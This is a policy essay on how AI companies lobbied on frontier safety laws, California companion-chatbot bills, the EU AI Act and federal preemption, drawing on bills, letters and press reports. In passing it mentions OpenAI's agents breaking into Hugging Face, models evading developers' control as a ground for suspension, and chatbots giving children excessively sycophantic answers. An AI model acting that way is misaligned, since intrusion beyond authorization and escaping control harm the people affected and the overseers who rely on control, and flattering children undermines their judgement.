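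A change in what OpenAI expected from lawmakers may explain more. By May 2026, two states had frontier laws and a third was about to pass one. Lehane told WIRED that month that OpenAI's policy work now centred on getting similar state laws passed. OpenAI wants states to agree on common rules and Congress to adopt them in a federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three state laws already have nearly identical definitions and requirements. A company that no longer expects to avoid regulation can still save money if it has to meet only one set of rules.

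Cost avoidance in this broader sense explains most of OpenAI's record. Simple cost avoidance doesn't explain its support for the Illinois audits, which went beyond anything American law had required. The entrenchment explanation fits 2026 better than earlier years, because OpenAI and Anthropic backed a new mandatory expense that year. But Google could afford audits as easily as either company, and its trade group opposed the bill.

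Anthropic's record fits sincere concern better than the other companies' records do. It opposed the ban on state laws despite some political damage, and it was the only one of the four to find merit in SB 1047 before the veto. But its requests in 2024 reduced the government's power to act before harm occurred, and its own bill in 2026 was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Supporting a law is also easier for a company that the law doesn't yet cover. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models had exceeded 10^26 operations, all from xAI or OpenAI. Epoch is estimating from outside the companies, though, and Anthropic has since proposed a lower threshold of 10^25, which would cover about fifteen more models.

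### Mild laws and weak-rule capture

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code, a set of voluntary international commitments, and a framework that Anthropic had proposed to lawmakers. It concluded that the "most pro-regulatory" state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. By June 2026 nearly all of the frameworks required developers to write and publish a safety plan and to assess and reduce their models' risks.

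That pattern would be expected if industry influence weakens rules, the kind of capture that most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared. But it rests on few cases, since only four of the six bills had reached a governor by then and only SB 1047 had been vetoed. The clauses dropped along the way are stronger evidence: the audits in California and New York, New York's whistleblower protections, and the shutdown requirement, which none of the newer bills revived.

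Some of those clauses may have been worth dropping. CSIS thinks New York probably dropped its distillation rule because it would have missed small, powerful models built by other methods. CSIS prefers to call the process a "coevolution" of governments and companies, in which the same few developers, researchers and campaigners took part everywhere. It adds that companies may prefer flexible rules without wanting to do less about safety.

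The removal of New York's audit requirement comes closest to proven capture. The legislature had voted for the requirement, but it disappeared from the text after industry groups lobbied Governor Hochul. Seven months later, Illinois enacted much the same requirement with the support of two leading developers, so it was not unworkable. Proving capture would also require evidence of what the companies or their trade groups asked for in the negotiations, and of whether Hochul had doubts of her own.

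A law that copies industry practice still has an effect, because it makes it harder for companies to quietly abandon promises such as testing their models. All three leading developers have done this with some of their promises, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The law also applies to companies that never adopted the practice. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index by the Future of Life Institute, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

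The weakness of such laws is that they hold a company to a plan it wrote itself. Anthropic warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices". A year later it endorsed SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the state laws look like weakened rules that are still worth having.

### Money

The industry spent a record $130 million on AI lobbying in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, among the big spenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, a new high for each company. Such sums show how much an issue matters to a company but not what the company wanted. American disclosure forms list the subjects and often the bills a lobbyist worked on, but not which side the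 client took.

Election spending is easier to interpret, because campaign funds name the candidates they support and oppose. Leading the Future, a fund that favours light regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in reported commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta reportedly put tens of millions of dollars into each of two funds of its own. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

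In November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding on the RAISE Act, Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York assembly member, had sponsored the bill and was running for Congress. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was helping to fund the campaign against him with his own money, not the company's, but OpenAI would later say it had supported the law.

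## How companies have lobbied on rules for existing products

AI companies have often resisted rules on their existing products, mostly through trade associations. They might do this whether they were using frontier rules to divert attention from product rules or simply avoiding costs, so resistance alone doesn't show which motive they had. It would be better evidence of a diversion if a company offered a frontier rule in place of a product rule, or kept objecting to a product bill after legislators had fixed the wording it objected to.

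### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by how risky its use is. The first draft proposed treating all AI used in employment or education as high-risk, a label that brings strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. This approach was harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which might write a poem for one customer and sort job applications for another.

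OpenAI wanted its models kept out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes its campaign, using documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and, according to the Commission's record, expressed concern that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper in which it argued that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, "is not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

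OpenAI also made narrower requests in the white paper. It asked officials to drop a proposed amendment that would have classed a generative system as high-risk if its text or images could falsely pass for a person's work, and to rely instead on the Act's duty to label AI-generated content. It wanted exceptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to select from. It also wanted to be able to update models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

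The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, before final negotiations, largely gave OpenAI what it had asked for. It left out the amendment and added an exemption for systems that merely help people make decisions. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI may not have been the main cause of these changes. Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on large AI providers, as had Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that deliberately put AI to a high-risk use.

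OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked how it deployed its models safely, that it had commented on the draft as it stood then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It had a fair point about the draft, since a model that writes birthday cards doesn't need the same oversight as one that rejects job applicants. But its solution moved the duties onto its customers, who can check how they use a model but not how OpenAI trained it.

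This case partly supports the deflection charge, because a lighter rule on model makers replaced a stricter one that would have covered products on sale. Instead of the high-risk label, Parliament gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category.

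However, the lighter rule applied to current models, and OpenAI began lobbying almost a year before it proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence. A wish to avoid costs is enough to explain its lobbying in 2022. The contrast became sharper in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked American senators to require licences for powerful future models and also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon said it had no plans to leave.

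Rules on automated decisions have met resistance in the United States too. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring reasonable care to avoid discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In 2025 its legislature postponed the law before it took effect. The delay saves companies money whatever caused it, but it doesn't show that anyone offered to support frontier rules in exchange.

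### Two California chatbot bills

In September 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. The stricter was AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, holding sexually explicit conversations, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of the facts or the child's safety (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 1064*, 2025). The attorney general could have enforced the law, and children who suffered harm could have sued.

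The other bill, state senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, became the disclosure and self-harm law described earlier. It required operators to follow certain procedures, while AB 1064 would have banned offering minors a product that could foreseeably harm them.

Six trade and business groups registered opposition to AB 1064, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), but no AI developer did. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) found that TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying in the first half of 2025, spread over many bills. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, reported about $94,000. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up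 incubator Y Combinator, bought more than 90 digital advertisements on California politics in three months. In more than two dozen of them, it warned that AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms".

The trade groups also opposed SB 243 at first. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress changed their position after legislators exempted video games and smart speakers, delayed some requirements and dropped independent audits. TechNet still had concerns about the bill, but in 2026 it told legislators that the legislature had removed the audits "following industry engagement" over costs and the disclosure of proprietary information. This statement is stronger evidence than critics usually have of why a clause was removed, although lobbyists like to take credit. Common Sense Media and two other groups withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final vote. One of them, the California branch of the American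 Academy of Pediatrics, feared that the bill would become "an empty gesture".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message (reproduced in California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025), he warned that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He cited SB 243 as his answer to the dangers AB 1064 addressed and promised to work on another bill in 2026. The milder law thus helped defeat the stricter one, much as Amba Kak and her colleagues at AI Now feared a weak federal law would. But both bills regulated the same products, and no frontier rule was involved.

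Less than 24 hours after the veto, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer personalities that could "act like a friend" and, from December, erotica for verified adults. In *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), published by her office, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, called the announcement proof that AI companies "will always choose profits over children's lives". AB 1064 would have let adults use these features, but from 2027 it would have required companies to make a reasonable determination that a user was not a child. A chatbot that acts like a friend is also more likely to meet the bill's definition of a companion. The bill would therefore have restricted something OpenAI was about to sell, as the deflection argument assumes product rules do.

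### Whether the wording was the problem

The trade groups said they shared the bill's aim but objected to its drafting. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), which TechNet and three other groups co-signed, went through the definition of a companion chatbot clause by clause. To qualify, a chatbot had to simulate a lasting humanlike relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. CCIA argued that nearly every chatbot remembers context and will discuss personal matters, and that the bill didn't define an "emotion-based" question. A chatbot that prompted a child to keep a journal might count as a companion chatbot.

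Parts of the letter are careless. CCIA thanked legislators for excluding customer-service chatbots from the definition, then gave a technical-support chatbot as an example of a product the bill might catch by mistake. It also estimated that, in the worst case, the bill could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. CCIA reached the higher figure by applying a forecast 15 percent rise in economic output from AI to the state's $266 billion in tax revenue and assuming that California would miss nearly all of the gain, even though AB 1064 restricted only companion chatbots for minors.

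The breadth of the definition can't have been the main objection either, because CCIA and the Chamber of Progress accepted SB 243, whose definition is also broad. It covers any chatbot that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, with some exemptions, and TechNet later complained that this included general-purpose systems. A loose definition matters much less when a law requires a notice and a suicide-prevention protocol than when it bars companies from serving minors.

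The trade groups had a better argument about foreseeability. A company can take reasonable care to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice about dieting, but it can't easily show that the chatbot isn't capable of giving it. The rule on validating a child's beliefs was awkward too, and opponents gave the example of a seven-year-old asking ChatGPT about Santa Claus. Newsom shared the worry that companies would respond by shutting minors out. About two weeks after the veto, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would bar under-18s, though no law required it. This shows that excluding minors was commercially possible for a service built around companionship, though it would have been a much greater loss for students who use ChatGPT for homework.

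By July 2026, New York had passed a chatbot bill that drew on AB 1064's language, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that California legislators used when they tried again to pass one of their own.

### The ballot measure

After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed putting similar rules to California voters in November 2026. OpenAI responded in December 2025 with a rival measure that, CalMatters (2026) reported, mirrored a bill Newsom had already signed that year. Voters could have had to choose between a strict new law and one close to existing law.

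In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it wrote the joint measure, which would require companies to estimate users' ages, prevent simulated romance with children, give parents control over their children's AI use, stop advertising targeted at children, and undergo independent safety audits. The attorney general would enforce it. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) adds that the measure would bar companies from sharing children's data without parental consent. The partners dropped two parts of Common Sense Media's original plan, a ban on smartphones in schools and a rule against minors using any chatbot capable of erotic conversation.

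The dropped rule on erotic conversation resembled the most contentious part of AB 1064, because it depended on what a chatbot could do. Its removal is the best evidence that OpenAI joined the measure to head off something stricter. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that two campaign groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, said the measure would shield companies from accountability. Children Now, another advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in it. In March 2026 opponents published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". A law that voters pass is also harder to strengthen later, because California's legislature generally can't amend it without voters' approval unless the measure itself allows that.

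Yet the joint measure went well beyond SB 243, particularly on audits, which legislators had just removed from that bill. It needed 874,641 signatures to reach the voters, but OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, and the question went back to the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the new bills, SB 1119 in the Senate and AB 2023 in the Assembly, set out to build on the measure's framework. If OpenAI wanted to keep legislators away from the subject, it failed, and the framework it had endorsed became the starting point for a law.

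| | AB 1064 | SB 243 | Joint ballot measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection for minors | No companion chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Notices, break reminders and a self-harm protocol | Age checks, parental controls and limits on advertising | Age checks, risk assessments, time limits and parental controls |
| Independent audits | No | Dropped before passage | Yes | Yes |
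| Who could enforce it | Attorney general and children who suffered harm | People injured by a violation | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and, in a narrowed set of cases, families |
| Outcome | Vetoed, October 2025 | Signed, October 2025 | Halted, 2026 | Signed, September 2026 |

### SB 1119

SB 1119 replaced AB 1064's flat prohibition with a list of requirements for companies. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), the signed law requires operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot that children can use, they must assess its risks and document how they will reduce them. By default, children can use the chatbot for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, they get no push notifications, and the chatbot doesn't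 remember earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, though the law makes some allowance for memory from the age of 16.

In July 2026 three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, still opposed the redrafted bill unless legislators amended it. They objected to the audits, the annual risk assessments, the fixed time limits and a ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers, meaning flattery strong enough to undermine a child's judgement. TechNet argued that nobody yet had evidence on whether SB 243 was working, and detailed how the bill would overlap with it. For example, both required a crisis protocol for the same conversation, but with different procedures.

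TechNet was right about the overlap, and legislators dealt with much of it. The final law removes SB 243's separate duties towards users an operator knows to be minors. But the groups also objected to audits of any kind, which no rewording could have resolved, so their position in 2026 looks partly like a drafting complaint and partly like a refusal to accept outside checks.

The committee's list that July didn't include OpenAI among the bill's supporters or opponents. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, supported the bill and praised its "thoughtful, meaningful safeguards". The letter endorsed the bill's main requirements, including independent audits and limits on targeted advertising, but didn't mention families' right to sue, which the legislature had narrowed that day. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*,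 drawing on a Politico report, said that Altman had tried to speak to the governor the week before the bill passed. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was involved in the amendments.

OpenAI's interest in the bill's treatment of memory is easier to trace. The July text would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. OpenAI told Newsom that memory was "integral" to ChatGPT's safety features for teenagers because it helps the system detect worrying patterns over time, and it thanked legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". Memory may improve safety, but it also gives users more reason to return to a chatbot. The final text gave OpenAI some of what it wanted, but only for older teenagers.

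Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported the law on the day Newsom signed it.

OpenAI could support the bill more easily by then than a year earlier, because ten days before it wrote to Newsom it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which already included parental controls and break reminders. The law still added burdens, such as audits, the two-hour default and the possibility of lawsuits. The existing lawsuits against OpenAI and the certainty that California would pass something are likelier reasons for supporting a law on children's chatbots than the jump in AI capabilities, which Lehane gave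 as OpenAI's reason for changing its mind on some California bills.

The American Innovators Network, a start-ups' lobby, opposed the bill, arguing that yearly assessments and audits would cost start-ups disproportionately. The law's definition of an operator excludes some educational and workplace chatbots, but not small companies. The network's allies have usually made the argument about start-ups' costs against frontier rules. Here the network made it against a product rule that the established company supported.

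### When a trade group speaks for its members

Much of the evidence that leading AI companies resist product rules comes from trade groups. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064. A group's position is not necessarily that of every member, though a company may be happy to let an association oppose a popular bill on its behalf.

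It is risky to assume that a company shares every position its trade association takes. In 2026, OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, which TechNet had opposed unless amended, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's compulsory audits, which TechNet criticised. Since members can disagree in public when they want to, a company that stays quiet while its association fights a bill has at least decided that the bill isn't worth a public disagreement.

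OpenAI made some public comments on AB 1064 and the milder SB 243. WIND's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*, a Chicago radio station's news report, quotes the company praising Newsom for signing SB 243. The Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* adds that OpenAI called the governor's decision "responsible" after claiming that it had never officially registered opposition to AB 1064. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned for the bill, calls that claim "probably" false but gives no evidence. OpenAI is not on the official list of opponents, which supports its claim, although a company can lobby legislators without being listed. The title of Bauer-Kahan's press release accuses OpenAI of lobbying against child-safety legislation, but her statement in the release blames "the tech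 industry".

The Tech Oversight Project also describes OpenAI as bankrolling the election fund Leading the Future, but Greg Brockman gave his own money, not the company's. The distinction matters when establishing what OpenAI as a company has asked for.

OpenAI's white paper, which officials kept, is strong evidence that the company resisted strict treatment of its existing products in Europe. On AB 1064, it is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI preferred the milder bill, but not that it led the campaign against the stricter one. The case against Anthropic is weaker because its connection to that campaign is its membership of TechNet. To show that Anthropic promotes frontier rules while resisting product rules, critics would need a letter, a meeting record or a lobbyist's instructions, of the kind TIME obtained about OpenAI.

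## Whether frontier rules push aside rules on existing products

A frontier rule could displace rules on existing products by taking up attention that lawmakers and the public would otherwise give them, or by including a clause that stops states from regulating products. Lost attention is hard to measure because nobody can see which bills a less distracted legislature would have passed, but a clause can be checked in the bill's text.

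### Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the attention argument on members of the public in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 participants in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

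Each participant joined one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about harms AI is already causing, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

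Headlines warning of catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If such warnings distract people from immediate harms, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of those harms. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted P value is the chance of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

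| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
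| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases in concern about immediate harms, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, although only one of the increases is statistically significant. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The article's abstract says without qualification that warnings don't diminish worry about immediate harms, while the results section more cautiously calls the effects mixed. A large drop in concern looks unlikely on this evidence, but a small one remains possible.

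Participants also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Legislators who wanted votes therefore had a reason to work on product rules even while warnings about extinction filled the news.

The experiments don't test competition for scarce time, which is what critics of the companies care about most. Survey respondents can rate every risk highly, but a committee with limited hearing days has to choose among them. Reading a few headlines is also weaker exposure than years of lobbying and private briefings. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they answered two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

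*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention inside institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

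*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. For each effect that critics attribute to talk of extinction, it examines whether the effect occurred, whether the talk caused it, and whether it drew anyone away from present harms. Critics say, for example, that the talk increased investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting race made people worry about extinction. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms, but this concern is about lobbying and would hold even if the executives never mentioned extinction.

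### What legislatures did in 2026

In 2026 legislators in 34 states considered close to 100 bills on chatbots, and at least a dozen became law. Only California, New York and Illinois had frontier laws, and their legislatures also acted on AI products. This suggests that frontier rules did not use up the time for product rules. California's legislature passed SB 53 in the same month as its two bills on companion chatbots, SB 243 and AB 1064. New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill about a year after the RAISE Act, and Illinois had restricted the use of AI in therapy before it took up SB 315.

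These figures show that frontier bills haven't stopped legislatures from regulating products, but not how many product laws the states would have passed otherwise. A legislature with a large staff and an interest in technology will tend to pass more laws of every kind, which could hide some crowding out. Counting laws also gives SB 243, which requires notices and self-harm protocols, the same weight as a law as strict as AB 1064 would have been. And a single frontier law in California reaches most of the world's leading developers, so three frontier laws may matter more than their number suggests.

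Chatbots that harm children draw attention from parents, newspapers and both political parties. Nobody campaigns as hard for rejected job applicants or tenants, so if frontier bills do take up legislators' time, that time would probably come from work on hiring, lending and housing rules, which a count of chatbot bills would not show.

Colorado's law on automated decisions is the clearest case of a product rule that failed after passing, and no frontier law was involved. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how it happened. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state in federal court. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case against the law, and Colorado's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement completely. By June the state's lawmakers were advancing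 a narrower replacement, which Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, expected the governor to sign. xAI develops frontier models, so this is good evidence that a leading company will attack a product rule without needing to offer a frontier rule in exchange.

Congress has been slow to pass both frontier rules and rules on existing AI products. In April 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, but it has passed no frontier law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists five major federal bills on chatbots by June 2026 and finds little movement towards enacting AI bills of any kind. Companies that wanted to block federal product rules could have relied on Congress's usual slowness.

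### From the moratorium to the White House framework

Federal preemption overrides state law. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, explains that a moratorium only pauses states' authority for a limited time and needs no federal standard to replace what it pauses. Preemption can set either a minimum or a maximum standard. The think tank's preferred model is the Clean Air Act, which sets a national baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. The technology industry has mostly asked for a federal standard that states can't exceed.

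The moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have done the most damage to product rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have barred states from enforcing most restrictions on AI for ten years, but let them keep laws that made AI easier to deploy. It also covered automated decision software, so it would have applied to hiring tools and chatbots as well as frontier models. Supporters offered a five-year version as a compromise, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the budget bill.

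Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he warned that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". A bipartisan group of state attorneys general also opposed it.

The deflection argument predicts that companies will accept frontier duties in exchange for relief from product rules. The moratorium instead offered them relief from both kinds of rules with no duties in return, and the chief executive most associated with frontier rules campaigned against it.

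President Trump then pursued the same goal without Congress. A draft executive order leaked in November 2025, and *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes its description of SB 53 as resting on "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. The draft blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for both California's frontier law and Colorado's product law, and so used the accusation of capture to justify overriding both kinds of rule. The order that Trump signed in December couldn't override state law by itself, but it set up the Justice Department task force that joined xAI's case against Colorado.

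In spring 2026 the White House published a framework for the AI legislation it wanted from Congress. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), states would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Apart from a few such exceptions, states could not regulate AI development, penalise developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models, or burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

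That last restriction would greatly limit product regulation. An employer may lawfully read job applications and reject most of them, so a state couldn't require a notice or a bias assessment just because the employer used software to read them. A rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but without the assessment most likely to reveal the discrimination.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

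The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026, combined duties on frontier AI with preemption of state laws. It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates the development of an AI model". States could still have enforced general laws and rules on what happens after deployment, such as how a company offers or uses an AI product.

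The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws don't clearly separate development from deployment. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but if it also required a company to change how it trained, tested or designed the model before release, a court might have treated that requirement as a rule on development. A developer could then have challenged a chatbot law's requirement for a safer model without challenging its requirement for a warning label.

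Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

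The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, names the subjects it takes from the states. Under section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning three subjects:

- disclosure of how a developer handles catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reports of safety incidents that bear on catastrophic harm

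A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The section then preserves four kinds of state law: general laws that don't target AI developers, rules on businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors from AI, and rules on a state's own purchases. The part on minors mentions self-harm content, age verification and parental controls, which covers most of what California requires of companion chatbots.

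The table applies three federal proposals to four sorts of state rule, on a plain reading of each proposal.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium, as first proposed | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer must assess its hiring tool for bias | Paused | Survives | Survives |
| A companion chatbot must follow a self-harm protocol | Paused | Survives, unless it dictates training or design | Survives |
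| A model's developer must test it for racial bias before release | Paused | Overridden for three years | Probably survives |
| A developer must publish a plan for catastrophic risks | Paused | Overridden for three years | Overridden with no end date |

The FRONTIER Act's effect is least certain for state rules that require developers to test for bias before release. Its preemption clause overrides only rules about catastrophic risk, which doesn't include racial bias. But the Act protects rules on the use of AI only if the state puts no obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. A company's lawyers could argue that Congress wouldn't have written that condition unless it meant to stop states from regulating developers at all. The better reading is that a condition on an exception can't broaden the rule, but adding a sentence to the Act that says so would avoid a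 lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict states for longer than the June draft, whose clause would have expired after three years, because section 9 has no expiry date. Section 9 also covers developers of any AI model, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. A state therefore couldn't require a catastrophe plan from the maker of a small model specialised in biology, and the bill wouldn't require one either. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

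The June draft also addressed a present harm: it would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor. None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections deals with layoffs. The omission may only reflect the sponsors' effort to cut a 269-page text down to its frontier provisions, and there is no evidence that an AI company asked for it. Still, it shows how a rule on present harms can drop out when lawmakers move the frontier provisions first.

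### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own frontier bill on Capitol Hill. Anthropic said the draft put its June framework into legislative language. The bill would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess the companies, which could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

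The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. As CNA summarises the report, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency or officer could suspend it.

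According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents. These are nearly the same subjects as in the FRONTIER Act. The draft also contained a broader provision, which Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that "suspend the development, deployment, or internal use of an AI model" to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

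*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, collected reactions from Calvin and others. Calvin thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. It would tell judges to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model running. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had joined Dean Ball in arguing for regulating companies instead of models, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock was milder, praising its provisions on auditors' access to information but objecting that without government licences, auditors would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price.

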